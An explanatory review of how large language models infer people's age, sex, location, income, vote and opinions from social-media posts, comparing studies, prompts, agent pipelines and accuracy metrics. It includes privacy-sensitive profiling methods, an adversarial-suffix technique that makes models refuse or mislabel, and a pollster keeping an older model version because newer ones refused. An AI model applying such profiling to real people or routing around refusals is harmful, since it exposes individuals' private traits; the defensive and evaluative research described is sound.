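# Inferring people's demographics and opinions from their social-media histories with large language models, and how accurate it is

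## What is inferred from a post history, and how accuracy is measured

Large language models can infer a person's age, sex, location, income, party, vote and views on an issue from what the person has posted on social media. Some pollsters now use these inferences in place of interviews, and social scientists use them to work out whose opinions a large set of posts represents. A *post history* is the posts, profile text, pictures and other traces that one account has left on a platform. An *inferred label* is the value a model assigns to a trait from that history, such as "age 45–54". A *self-report* is the value the person gave for the same trait, for example in a survey. How often the two agree depends on the trait and on how much the person posts. Published accuracy figures also depend heavily on what each study accepted as a correct answer.

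Take an invented account, Dana's. Her profile text reads "Nurse, mom of two, opinions my own", and her recent posts include these:

- "43 today. The kids made pancakes and only burned half."
- "Two feet of lake-effect snow and the Sabres lost. Perfect weekend."
- "Third night shift in a row and the break room coffee machine has died."
- "Eggs are up again. Nobody in Washington has bought groceries in ten years."

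Her job and sex are stated in the account, and her year of birth can be worked out from the birthday post and its date. Her interest in the Sabres, Buffalo's hockey team, suggests she lives in Buffalo, New York, but a fan an hour away in Rochester could have written the same thing. Her job as a nurse narrows her own pay to a range, but household income also depends on whether anyone else at home earns. Nothing in the account indicates her race. The post about eggs shows irritation with politicians, but a supporter of either party could have written it. If the form has a box for her last vote and no "unknown" option, a model may well guess, and nothing in the finished table will show that this answer is less certain than her age.

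Real accounts also leave many traits unclear. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) read 520 Reddit profiles and tried to establish eight traits for each. They could assign only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible labels, including sex for 311 profiles and income for 53, even though they had picked forums where people were likely to give away personal details. But a slight hint can be enough. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

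### Facts, past acts and attitudes

A person's age is a fact that they know and documents can confirm. Location is also a fact, although it can change between posts. Race and gender are less clearly matters of fact, because most forms treat the person's own answer as correct. When raters judge someone's race from a selfie, they measure how that person looks to strangers.

Who Dana last voted for has a definite answer, but the ballot is secret, so a researcher can only ask her, and people may misremember or answer untruthfully. Inferred votes are easier to check in bulk than other inferred traits, because election officials publish the totals.

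Party leaning and opinions on issues are attitudes, and no outside record of them exists. The closest substitute is the person's answer to another question, which changes with the wording, the date and the audience. A person can be a registered Democrat, have voted Republican in the last election and call herself an independent, so a study that infers "party" has to specify which of these it is inferring.

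Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, showed that even human readers have trouble inferring opinions from tweets. They recruited raters to judge tweets by 1,129 Americans who had answered surveys and shared their Twitter usernames. From a tweet, the raters judged whether its author was for, against or neutral on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns or vaccines. Their judgments matched the survey well for some positions. Leaving out neutral respondents, over 90% of the people they called pro-Trump or anti-mask had said the same in the survey. But they correctly identified almost none of the neutral respondents on any of the four subjects, although 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines by the survey's measure.

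Part of that gap comes from how survey answers were labeled. Someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral, though a reader of her tweets might reasonably have called her pro-vaccine. Part comes from the tweets, since many parents complained about homeschooling while supporting the lockdown.

What people post can also differ from what they think. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social-media users about this difference and interviewed 20. Users who had larger audiences and felt less supported were less likely to voice an opinion, and those who did often shifted it towards what they saw as the group's norm. Even a model that interpreted posts perfectly would therefore recover only the opinions people posted.

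### Who does this, and what they did before

Pollsters want to use post histories because far fewer than one in ten of the Americans they dial at random now take part in polls, and a post history can be analysed without anyone answering a call. Social scientists have millions of posts but don't know who wrote them, so they cannot tell whether an opinion is common in general or only among young men on one site. People who build simulated populations, in which language models play the part of survey respondents, want profiles of real people to model their characters on. Platforms want to personalise recommendations, and advertisers and campaigns want to aim messages at particular groups. Governments also have uses for profiles, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, warn about state-run influence operations.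 They also found that a model with web access needs only a username to start from.

Researchers pursued these aims before language models, predicting personal traits from Facebook Likes, browsing histories and music listening records. From 2013, a yearly competition called PAN asked teams to guess authors' age and gender from their writing. These systems learned from users whose traits were already known. A late and ambitious example is M3, which Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) built in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* to sort Twitter accounts in 32 languages by gender, four age bands and whether an organisation ran them. It ignored tweets and used only the username, display name, biography and profile picture. To train it, the team searched biographies for phrases such as "26 y/o dude" and found about 4 million accounts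 with a known gender and 1.2 million with a known age. They then enlarged both sets using machine translation and the system's own most confident guesses.

A language model can infer these traits without being trained for the task. Staab and colleagues wrote one prompt, pasted in a user's comments and got answers on eight traits from nine off-the-shelf models. On a single piece of text, the gain in accuracy over trained classifiers can be small. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on telling Republicans from Democrats by one debate contribution. GPT-4o scored a macro F1 (explained below) of 0.647, against 0.612 for the paper's best trained classifier. The larger change is that more people can do this, because writing a prompt takes an afternoon, whereas building M3 took a research team and millions of examples.

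### What counts as the right answer

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing inferred labels with *reference labels*, the labels a study treats as correct. Reference labels vary widely between studies, and the choice limits the conclusions that a study's accuracy figures can support.

Self-reports are the best standard for most purposes because they are usually what the inferred labels are supposed to replace. Alizadeh and colleagues checked models against the survey answers of 1,384 people whose X (formerly Twitter) accounts were still active. The weakness of self-reports is that they cover only people who agree to take part. In the surveys that Joseph and colleagues used, 14% of respondents supplied a Twitter name, and only about half of the 15,160 valid names belonged to someone who had ever tweeted. Self-reports also go out of date. Alizadeh and colleagues' participants filled in their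 survey in 2018, and a 22-year-old from that year was 29 by 2025. Researchers can calculate a participant's current age from an old survey, but not their current party leaning.

Many studies take a person's true traits from the account itself, using sources such as a birthday post, pronouns in a biography, or "flair", the short tag Reddit users attach to their names. This takes little effort and is mostly accurate, but it covers only people who disclose. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) compares 40,030 Reddit users who gave their age and gender with 177,721 who did not, and those who disclosed posted slightly more. Researchers also have to hide the disclosure, or the model can read the trait directly instead of inferring it. M3's builders replaced the revealing word in each biography with a blank marker, and *GraphProfiler* (2026), which tests a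 profiling method on Reddit flair, filters out comments that disclose the trait directly.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested GPT-5 on X users who had posted about their own birthdays, and replaced anyone whose age, gender or race was ambiguous. These rules make the reference labels reliable, but they also remove the accounts a model would be most likely to get wrong.

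Forum membership is a looser proxy for party affiliation. For their Reddit data, Lee and colleagues counted users as Republican if they were well received in the forum r/Conservative and as Democratic if they were well received in r/democrats. Five people then guessed each user's party from sampled comments, and the majority guess matched the forum label 92% of the time, which supports the labels. But everyone in the test was a partisan whom fellow partisans had upvoted. Success on this test shows that a model can tell committed Republicans from committed Democrats, but most of the electorate belongs to neither group.

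When users have neither been surveyed nor stated their traits, researchers often label them by reading their posts. Staab and colleagues did this, dropped the labels they were unsure of, and kept 1,066. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of those. This figure measures agreement with a careful human reader on traits that such a reader could work out, and it excludes the roughly three-quarters of user-trait pairs that had no reference label. Human readers also disagree with each other. When Wang, Hale and colleagues paid people to judge Twitter profiles, agreement was 0.81 for gender and 0.57 for age, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

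Some reference labels come from another model. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) took most of the sex and age labels for its thousands of podcast speakers from software that classifies voices. Three listeners checked 50 recordings for each trait, and their majority judgment matched the software's label 98% of the time for sex but only 64% for age. Not every study has such a check. *Polarization by Default* (2026) labels X authors by giving two language models the same prompt, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and relies on the labels where they agree. Two models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake, so their agreement shows only that the labels are consistent.

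Researchers know the correct labels for invented users because they chose them. Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o generate tweets, biographies and pictures for 48 made-up users with assigned ages, politics and incomes, then posted them on real X accounts, 27 of which were not suspended. But the posts reflect GPT-4o's own associations with, say, a low-income conservative woman, and another model may infer the traits correctly only because it has learned the same associations.

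### Reading an accuracy figure

Suppose 100 users have given their ages in a survey: 15 are 18–24, 70 are 25–64 and 15 are 65 or over. One method of inferring their ages ignores the posts and labels everyone 25–64. The other uses a model to predict each user's age group from their posts. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Self-reported age | Users | Recall, "25–64" for everybody | Model's label: 18–24 | Model's label: 25–64 | Model's label: 65+ | Recall, model |
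|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15 | 0% | 9 | 6 | 0 | 60% |
| 25–64 | 70 | 100% | 10 | 52 | 8 | 74% |
| 65+ | 15 | 0% | 0 | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| All | 100 | accuracy 70%, macro F1 0.27 | 19 | 64 | 17 | accuracy 70%, macro F1 0.62 |

*Accuracy* is the share of labels that are right. The model gets 9, 52 and 9 users right, which is 70%. Labeling everybody "25–64" also gives 70%, so the model is no more accurate than the *majority-class baseline*, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common category.

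Alizadeh and colleagues report only accuracy and compare it with random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time for their four age bands. But one band covers ages 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey sample was 33, so guessing that band for everyone would very probably have been right more than half the time. They also merged the three middle answers into one category on each of the social class and politics questions, which raises the accuracy that guessing alone can reach for those traits too.

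*Recall* is the share of people truly in a category whom the method puts there. A method that labels everyone 25–64 has perfect recall for that group and none for any other. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer the traits of 1,000 survey respondents from single posts. Claude, Anthropic's model, was right about race 79% of the time, but 79% of the panel was white, so labelling everyone white would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly labelled 96% of the white respondents, 22% of the Hispanic ones, 17% of the Black ones and between 0 and 3% of each remaining group. A researcher who used those labels to study Black users would have missed about five in six of them.

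*Macro F1* summarizes this in one number. For each category, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of people the method put in the category who belong there. F1 is twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of the people in the category and the people the method put in it. For the model's 18–24s, that is (2 × 9) / (15 + 19), or 0.53. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the categories, so the 15 users in the oldest group count as much as the 70 in the middle group. The model scores 0.62 and the constant answer 0.27.

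A macro-F1 score needs to be compared with a baseline. With two equally common categories, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always choosing the same category scores 0.33, and both scores fall as the number of categories grows. M3 scored 0.425 on age across its 32 languages, which is well below its 0.915 on gender but more than twice the 0.187 it would have scored by always choosing the most common of the four age bands.

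*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence in its labels matches how often they are right. Suppose the model in the table gave 50 of its labels 90% confidence and the other 50 labels 50% confidence. If it is well calibrated, 45 of the first group and 25 of the second are right, for the same total of 70. If it had given all 100 labels 90% confidence, it would be overconfident, but its accuracy would still be 70%.

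A model's confidence ratings can help separate accurate labels from inaccurate ones even when they aren't calibrated, so that a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular success rate. Lee and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from around 0.5 on the texts with the lowest rating to above 0.8 on those with the highest. Models can also be underconfident. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a test of a profiling system, 14 people scored the system's guesses about them from 0 to 5, and the model's own confidence averaged 0.68 points below their scores. This is weak evidence about models in general, because the sample was small and each person judged a description of themselves.

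If a model may answer "unknown", its evaluation should also report the share of accounts it labelled. In the test by Pagan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini gave no guess for between 76% and 99% of posts, depending on the trait. Where a model labelled fewer than a fifth of the posts, the team did not report its accuracy, because the posts it labelled are not representative of the rest.

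## How a model turns posts into a table of traits

Some systems never let the model answer "unknown". One is PoSSUM, which polls X users by reading their accounts, without contacting them. Cerina (2025) sets out its prompts and filters, from the first search for accounts to the finished row in the table. Roberto Cerina, of the University of Amsterdam, used PoSSUM to run five polls covering 4,982 users between August and October 2024, to estimate how Americans would vote for president. The model was the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reads pictures as well as text.

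### Finding and discarding accounts

Cerina bought basic access to posts on X, which cost $100 for 10,000 posts. That tier offers no random sample of a day's posts, so he searched by keyword among posts from the previous seven days. He combined the names of all the presidential candidates in one search, because separate searches would have returned too many posts about candidates who were rarely discussed, and so too many of their supporters. People who post about candidates also follow politics more closely than most voters do, so he drew half of the total from searches on randomly chosen trending topics. He describes the even split as arbitrary.

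PoSSUM then uses simple rules to drop anyone it has polled in the past 30 days or whose profile gives no location. GPT-4o could try to infer a location from the posts, but that tends to be less accurate and costs more. PoSSUM would have dropped Dana, the invented nurse from the previous section, if she had left her location blank, even though her posts point to western New York.

GPT-4o makes the remaining cuts, using the profile and usually a single post. It first judges whether the account belongs to a real person, which removes companies, news outlets and bots. It then names the person's US state, or writes "USA" if it can tell only the country, and PoSSUM drops anyone who seems to live abroad. Finally, GPT-4o infers sex, age, household income, race and 2020 vote, and PoSSUM checks whether the quota for that kind of person is full. In one example with a target of 1,500 people, the quota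 table has 435 kinds of person, and PoSSUM accepts at most six white women aged 45 to 54 who voted Democratic in 2020 and have household incomes between $75,000 and $100,000.

The quotas therefore match the population only to the extent that these quick guesses are right. If GPT-4o mistakes a 30-year-old for a 50-year-old, that person takes a place in the poll meant for someone older.

PoSSUM then downloads the latest 20 posts from each remaining account found through the political search, and the latest 40 from each one found through trending topics, whose owners may rarely mention politics. GPT-4o infers every trait again from this larger set, so someone admitted to the sample as a 35-to-44-year-old can end up in another age group in the final table.

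### Filling in the form

The main prompt has up to three parts: background information, the user's data and the instructions. The data include the username, display name, profile text, location, picture and dated posts. The instructions come with a list of questions, each with coded answers. Age, for example, is coded from A1 for "under 18" to A7 for "65 or older". Some questions cover things few people post about, such as how often the user trusts other people, which has five possible answers from "always" to "never".

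For each question, GPT-4o has to write an explanation, then the code it has chosen, then the category in words. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Putting the explanation first therefore means the reasoning can influence the choice of code, rather than only justify it afterwards, although the written reasoning may still leave out what determined the answer. OpenAI capped GPT-4o's output at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long form leaves little room to reason about each trait.

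Cerina wrote long descriptions for many of the possible answers. His description of "white" names about a dozen ancestries, from English to Syrian. He found that when the model is uncertain, it tends to give a neutral or majority answer, and that detailed categories can reduce this. Distinctive wording also makes it easier for a program to extract the answers into a table.

The instructions end with "YOU MUST GIVE AN ANSWER FOR EVERY TITLE!" This *forced choice* suits a pollster, whose weighting model needs every trait of every respondent. But GPT-4o must also pick the most likely category, which can distort totals even if its reasoning is perfect. Suppose the posts of 100 users contain no clue to income, and that 30 of the users are in the top income band while the other 70 are spread across four lower bands, with fewer than 30 in each. The top band is the best guess for every user, so a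 perfect guesser would put all 100 there, and the table would show 100% in the top band instead of the true 30%.

GPT-4o answers nearly all the questions in response to one prompt. Asking about each trait separately would keep a guess about age from affecting a guess about income, but Cerina would have had to pay to send the background and posts again each time. Using a single prompt creates an *order effect*. Once GPT-4o has written that Dana is white, that answer is part of the text from which it guesses her income and her trust in other people. This can help, since knowing someone's age makes it easier to guess whether they are married, but an early mistake can also lead to later ones.

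Cerina suggests shuffling the questions for each user so that order effects cancel out over a large sample. Shuffling stops any one trait from always coming first, but the answers can still influence each other. Whether race comes before or after income, the later answer leans towards what the model treats as typical given the earlier one, so the table can show a stronger link between race and income than really exists. He also wants traits whose population totals are known, such as age and sex, to come before those the poll is meant to discover, such as 2024 vote, so the questions can be shuffled only within each group.

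### Four ways to ask about the vote

Small changes in wording can change a model's guess about someone's vote, and Cerina had no good evidence about which wording was best. He used four:

- GPT-4o sees the account and a list of candidates that is the same for everyone.
- The list contains only the candidates on the ballot in the user's state. A preliminary prompt has GPT-4o write this list from ballot data.
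- The prompt adds the state's past election results. For Texas in 2020, these show that 31.7% of voting-age people chose Donald Trump, 28.3% chose Joe Biden and 39.1% did not vote.
- GPT-4o infers the vote in the same prompt as the user's other traits, so its answers on age, race and income can shape its answer on the vote.

The program takes the most common answer across the four wordings of the prompt and breaks ties at random. This is meant to remove mistakes that the model makes under only some wordings. But the same model reads the same posts each time, so if it misunderstands a joke or knows little about a new candidate, it will probably make the same mistake under all four.

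The state results and the inferred demographics also add information unrelated to the user's posts. Cerina compares using the state results to raking, in which pollsters adjust the weights of their respondents until the totals match known figures. This may make the poll's total more accurate but each row less informative about the person it describes. For example, the model predicts the vote of a Texan who never mentions politics partly from how other Texans voted.

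### The speculation score

GPT-4o also scores each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less support from the account. A score up to 20 means the posts or profile state the trait clearly. Scores from 41 to 60 mean there are some hints, and Cerina calls anything above 80 "highly speculative". Background such as state election results doesn't count as support. Dana's sex and age should score near 0 and her race near 100.

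More than half of the users in the five polls (2,814 of 4,982) had a score above 80 on at least one trait that the final vote model needed. High scores were more common when GPT-4o had labelled someone as white, low- or middle-income, or a non-voter in 2020. GPT-4o may default to these labels when the posts don't indicate the trait, or people with these traits may post less that reveals them. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

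The score differs from the confidence ratings in the previous section because it measures the evidence for a label, not the chance that the label is right. In a state where nine in ten people are white, "white" is a good guess for an account that reveals nothing, but that guess should still score close to 100. Cerina kept the speculative rows because including them made the polls match the election results better. He did not check individual labels or scores against the users' own answers, and he recommends that future studies do so by matching survey responses to accounts.

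### Other ways to read a history

The simplest alternative is to paste a user's whole history into one prompt and ask for the traits, as Staab and colleagues did. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of this kind and scores up to three guesses per trait. The model can then connect any two posts, however far apart. PoSSUM's window of 20 or 40 posts takes less compute but can miss a lot. If Dana posts every day, her birthday message drops out of a 20-post window within three weeks.

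Other systems divide the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AutoProfiler, whose roles are modelled on how police profile offenders. A Strategist decides the next step. A Retriever downloads ten posts or comments, and an Extractor searches them for personal details. For each detail, the Extractor records the type, up to three possible values, the supporting evidence and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. A Summarizer merges these into the existing profile, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions. The Strategist then requests the next batch, until there is nothing left to read.

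AutoProfiler has no fixed list of traits, so it records what it finds and doesn't have to fill in missing traits. With GPT-4, it kept an average of 86 details for each Reddit user. That is useful for investigating one person, but a pollster would still have to sort the details into common categories. Du and colleagues put the cost of running all the agents at $0.59 per Twitter user, compared with $0.23 for the Extractor alone. GPT-4 could name the public figure behind an account from 92% of the full profiles, compared with 72% of the Extractor's.

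To save space, AutoProfiler carries only the profile from one batch of posts to the next. A hint too weak to be recorded on its own is therefore lost, even if a later post would have clarified it.

*GraphProfiler* reads one post at a time and stores the people, places, jobs and themes in it as a network, with a link from each item to the post it came from. It can add new posts without rereading the old ones. For each trait, it runs a separate query that retrieves only the relevant part of the network. Its answers cite particular posts, which makes them easier to check than PoSSUM's written explanations. In one test, GPT-4o inferred that an invented user had a low income from posts about budgeting, part-time work and studying. When the team deleted the cited posts and rebuilt the network, the answer changed to "medium", but it stayed "low" when they deleted the same number of random posts.

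Lee and colleagues labelled texts separately and then combined the labels. They took up to 100 recent comments from each Reddit user and joined those from the same forum into one text. For each text, the model had to choose Republican or Democrat, even if the forum was about music, and rate its confidence. They tried three ways to combine the answers. Suppose a model labels three of a user's texts Republican, with confidence 2, 2 and 3, and two Democratic, with confidence 1 and 5:

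- A *majority vote* gives Republican, by three texts to two.
- A *confidence-weighted average* also gives Republican, because the Republican texts have 7 of the 13 confidence points.
- The *maximum-confidence* rule counts only the texts with the highest rating, so the single text rated 5 makes the user a Democrat.

The maximum-confidence rule did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. On Reddit texts that weren't about politics, it raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 for users. The confidence rating serves the same purpose as an "unknown" option, since the rule ignores texts on which the model was mostly guessing. But labelling texts separately prevents the model from combining clues about a person. For example, it can infer little about pay from a post about a third night shift unless it also sees the word "nurse" in the profile. Some answers are also lost to formatting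 errors, as GPT-4o returned correctly formatted output for 96% to 97% of texts.

A browsing model finds the posts itself. Alizadeh and colleagues gave models an account name and a list of categories, and two of their three prompts told the models to reply without further details. PoSSUM, by contrast, requires the model to explain first. Without an explanation, the researcher can't tell what the model read. The models still answered when X had suspended an account and only the name and picture were visible. For gender and politics, they did about as well on these accounts as on active ones, which suggests that they often relied on the name or picture for active accounts too. The French company Mistral's model also answered, mostly wrongly, and reported that it could not open individual accounts only when the team asked for an explanation.

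### What breaks in practice

Long histories are the most obvious problem. *GraphProfiler* compares three methods, all using GPT-4o, on 208 Reddit users who wrote 93,591 comments in total. It excludes anyone with 2,500 or more comments. The single-pass method failed for seven users whose histories were too long for GPT-4o to take in. AutoProfiler finished only 144 users, although its creators had designed it for long histories and reported that it could handle more than 1,500 comments. *GraphProfiler*'s own method finished all 208.

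Breaking up the history made the answers less accurate, though. Among users for whom all three methods gave an answer, the single pass was right about age and sex 94.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the network and 82.2% for AutoProfiler. Du and colleagues had found that AutoProfiler beat a single pass on every trait, but their test used invented users with short histories. When the *GraphProfiler* team ran both methods on the same invented users, the two performed almost equally well. The case for using agents on histories that fit in one prompt is therefore weak, and it gets weaker as models accept longer inputs.

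Refusals are harder to plan for. Newer versions of GPT-4o came out during the 2024 campaign, but Cerina stayed with the May version because the newer ones declined too many of his requests, though he gives no refusal rate. He blames the *instruction hierarchy*, a training method that teaches models to rank some instructions above others, and says it led the newer versions to treat some of his inputs as high-risk.

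Other researchers had no such trouble. Yan and colleagues write that requests to infer traits look harmless and do not normally trigger refusals, and Alizadeh and colleagues got no refusals from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 or a browsing version of Meta's Llama. PoSSUM's prompts were longer, included profile pictures and asked about race, which may explain the difference. A prompt that works on one version of a model may not work on the next, and the accounts that a model declines to label may differ from the rest.

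Users can also provoke refusals on purpose. Yan and colleagues wrote a program that adds a short string to the end of a person's text and repeatedly changes it at random, keeping the changes that make a model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On four small open models, this cut accuracy from 50–57% to below 7%. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so the team could not tune strings for GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 sometimes gave a guess even after starting to refuse, so the team searched for strings that made it answer wrongly instead, and its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%. A pipeline would detect a refusal, but it would store a wrong answer like any other.

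A model may answer differently when the prompt is reworded, even if it always gives an answer. Alizadeh and colleagues tried three prompts, each with either a username or a link to the profile, and found no combination that was best across models and traits. Du and colleagues compared Staab and colleagues' prompt with a longer, more instructive one. With GPT-4, the longer prompt did not raise accuracy by as much as 1.5 percentage points on any of eight traits, and with GPT-5 the two prompts tied on four of them. Average accuracy may therefore depend little on wording, but two prompts with the same average can be wrong about different people, which matters if the table is used to describe individuals.

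Changing the model may matter more. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured this for another task, reviewing scientific papers, with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the instructions or the software around the model shifted either version's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The gap should be much smaller for age, because reading an age off a birthday post takes less judgment than reviewing a paper. Inferring party leaning or trust in other people is closer to reviewing. If a pollster changed models between two waves of a poll, a difference between the models could look like a shift in public opinion. Cerina avoided this by using the same version for all five polls.

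A model's answers may change even when its version is fixed, because the company that runs it can change how it is served. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one model's answers to moral questions drifted although its version number stayed the same. One measured part of its bias halved, while a related part did not change. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. A later setup meant to restore the June behaviour made it reason in every run. The paper advises researchers to record the dates they collected answers as well as the model's name.

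No one can now repeat PoSSUM's 2024 polls exactly. OpenAI has updated GPT-4o without documenting every change, and a newer model's training data may include the election result.

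## How accurately age, sex, location, income and education are inferred

Sex is usually the easiest of these traits to infer. The main accuracy figures reported for OpenAI's models range from 78% to 98%. The choice of model explains little of that range, since GPT-4o alone scored 88.5% in one test and 78% in two others. The tests differ in whose accounts they use and in how the researchers determined the correct answers. For age, location and income, the figures also depend on how close a guess has to be to count as correct.

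### Traits that a reader could work out

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments that their 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. Many had written five or fewer. The researchers spent 112 hours reading the profiles and trying to label eight traits for each user: sex, age, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. They rated their certainty about each label from 1 to 5 and tested the models only on labels rated 3 or higher. Two researchers separately labelled the same part of the data, about a quarter of it, and agreed on 222 of the 246 labels where both were reasonably certain.

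The June 2023 version of GPT-4 read each user's comments in one prompt and listed three guesses per trait, starting with the most likely. The first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and at least one of the three was right for 95.2%.

An inferred age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label. A place or job had to mean the same thing as the label, so "Austin" matched "Austin, Texas, US". GPT-4 judged the cases that a program couldn't settle, and a person decided any that remained. Answers that were true but less specific than the label, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland, did not count as correct.

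Allowing three guesses makes some traits hard to get wrong, because the prompt offered only two options for sex and four for relationship status. These two traits supply 444 of the 1,066 labels. The extra guesses helped most visibly with income, where a second guess raised accuracy from 62.5% to 87%, partly because GPT-4 tended to put people with no income in the lowest paid band. Polls need one answer per person, so first-guess accuracy is the relevant figure for them.

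The test covers only traits that the researchers could work out, so GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy amounts to about 911 correct answers, or 22% of the 4,160 possible pairs of user and trait. Nobody knows how often it would have been right about the 3,094 pairs left out. Unlike GPT-4, the researchers could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, and 51 of their labels depended on a forum's name, such as r/Houston. GPT-4 got many of those right from the comments alone.

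Some users had stated the trait outright, so GPT-4 did not need to infer it. To find out how much GPT-4 relied on such statements, the researchers ran the comments through a Microsoft program that blanks out names, places, dates, ages and other numbers. Accuracy on the labels they had rated easiest fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. GPT-4 still named the right location for about 55% of users, down from 86%, using clues the program had left in, such as regional slang.

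The team also tested GPT-4 on a task from the 2018 PAN competition, which was to identify each user's sex from 100 of their tweets. Half the users were women, so guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-4 correctly classified 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90%. The best system competitors had trained for the task reached 82%, on different users from the same collection. The 90% is probably a better guide to how well GPT-4 infers sex from ordinary tweets than its 97.8% on Reddit, because the Reddit figure covers only users whose sex the researchers could work out.

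### Invented users

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the users. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a substitute, SynthPAI, for other researchers to test on. GPT-4 invented 300 people, each with a writing style and a profile covering the same eight traits. Copies of a language model then played these people in 103 discussion threads and wrote 7,823 comments, about 26 per person. They were instructed to reflect the profiles strongly without stating the traits outright. Forty people shown a mixture of these comments and real Reddit ones could tell which was which only 51.9% of the time.

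SynthPAI has labels for only 1,110 of its 2,400 pairs of person and trait, although the team knew the truth about all 300 invented people. GPT-4 marked the comments that revealed a trait, a person corrected the marks, and the team kept a label only if that person's reading matched the invented profile. The labels therefore leave out traits that this person couldn't infer or got wrong.

Before that last cut, the reader's labels matched the invented profiles 83% of the time, which measures how often labels made by reading are correct. The Reddit labels came from the same kind of reading, so some of them are probably wrong too, although the researchers had dropped the ones they doubted.

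Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models with the Reddit study's prompt and matching rules. GPT-4 did best, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. The table shows GPT-4's first-guess accuracy in both studies.

| Trait | Reddit users: labels | Reddit users: GPT-4 correct | Invented users: labels | Invented users: GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 141 | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 36 | 88.0% |
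| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 129 | 79.2% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 127 | 80.0% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 148 | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 232 | 73.9% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 139 | 73.0% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 158 | 66.7% |
| All | 1,066 | 85.5% | 1,110 | 76% |

GPT-4's overall score is about nine points lower on SynthPAI's invented users than on real Reddit users, mostly because the two datasets have different mixes of traits. Sex, the easiest trait to infer, makes up 26% of the Reddit labels and 13% of the SynthPAI labels. Occupation and income, which are much harder, make up 11% of the Reddit labels and 35% of the SynthPAI labels. If GPT-4 had been as accurate on each trait as it was on Reddit, its overall score on SynthPAI would still have fallen to 79%. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores on individual traits mainly to real people sometimes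 giving their age, city and income in a single post.

An overall accuracy figure for "personal traits" is hard to interpret without knowing which traits it averages. The income figures are less certain than the rest because the Reddit test had only 40 income labels, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

### What counts as a match

*GraphProfiler* (2026) compared three methods using GPT-4o on SynthPAI's invented users. Its own method, which stores a user's posts as a network, was right 86.7% of the time. The agent system AutoProfiler reached 88.3%, and a single pass over all the comments reached 88.7%. All three scored more than ten points above GPT-4's 76% on the same users.

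*GraphProfiler* used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a smaller set of 700 labels from 269 users, which earlier researchers had filtered. It also used a looser matching rule. If a model described Dana, the invented nurse from Buffalo, as "in her 40s", living in "New York State" and working as a "healthcare professional", Staab and colleagues' rule would count none of the three answers, because each is less precise than the truth. *GraphProfiler* could count all three, because it accepts an age range that contains the true age, a broader region that contains the true place and a compatible category of job. GPT-4o both made the guesses and judged the free-text answers.

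A loose rule is reasonable for measuring a threat to privacy, since a stalker gains something from knowing the right state. It is less useful to a pollster who needs to put Dana in the 35–44 group, because someone "in her 40s" could also be in the next group up.

Even the rule that both studies share, which accepts any age within five years, is generous when users are close in age. On a forum where most people are between 20 and 30, a method that answered "25" for everyone would be right about most of them. In SynthPAI, where ages are spread widely around an average of 40, giving everyone the same age would be right for roughly a third of users at most. An age accuracy of 80% is therefore more impressive on SynthPAI than on a student forum.

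### The few posts that carry the evidence

The network method in *GraphProfiler* correctly inferred age for 80.8% and sex for 88.5% of 208 Reddit users whose flair gave both. AutoProfiler's accuracy across all 208 was 57.0%, because the 64 users it failed to finish counted as misses.

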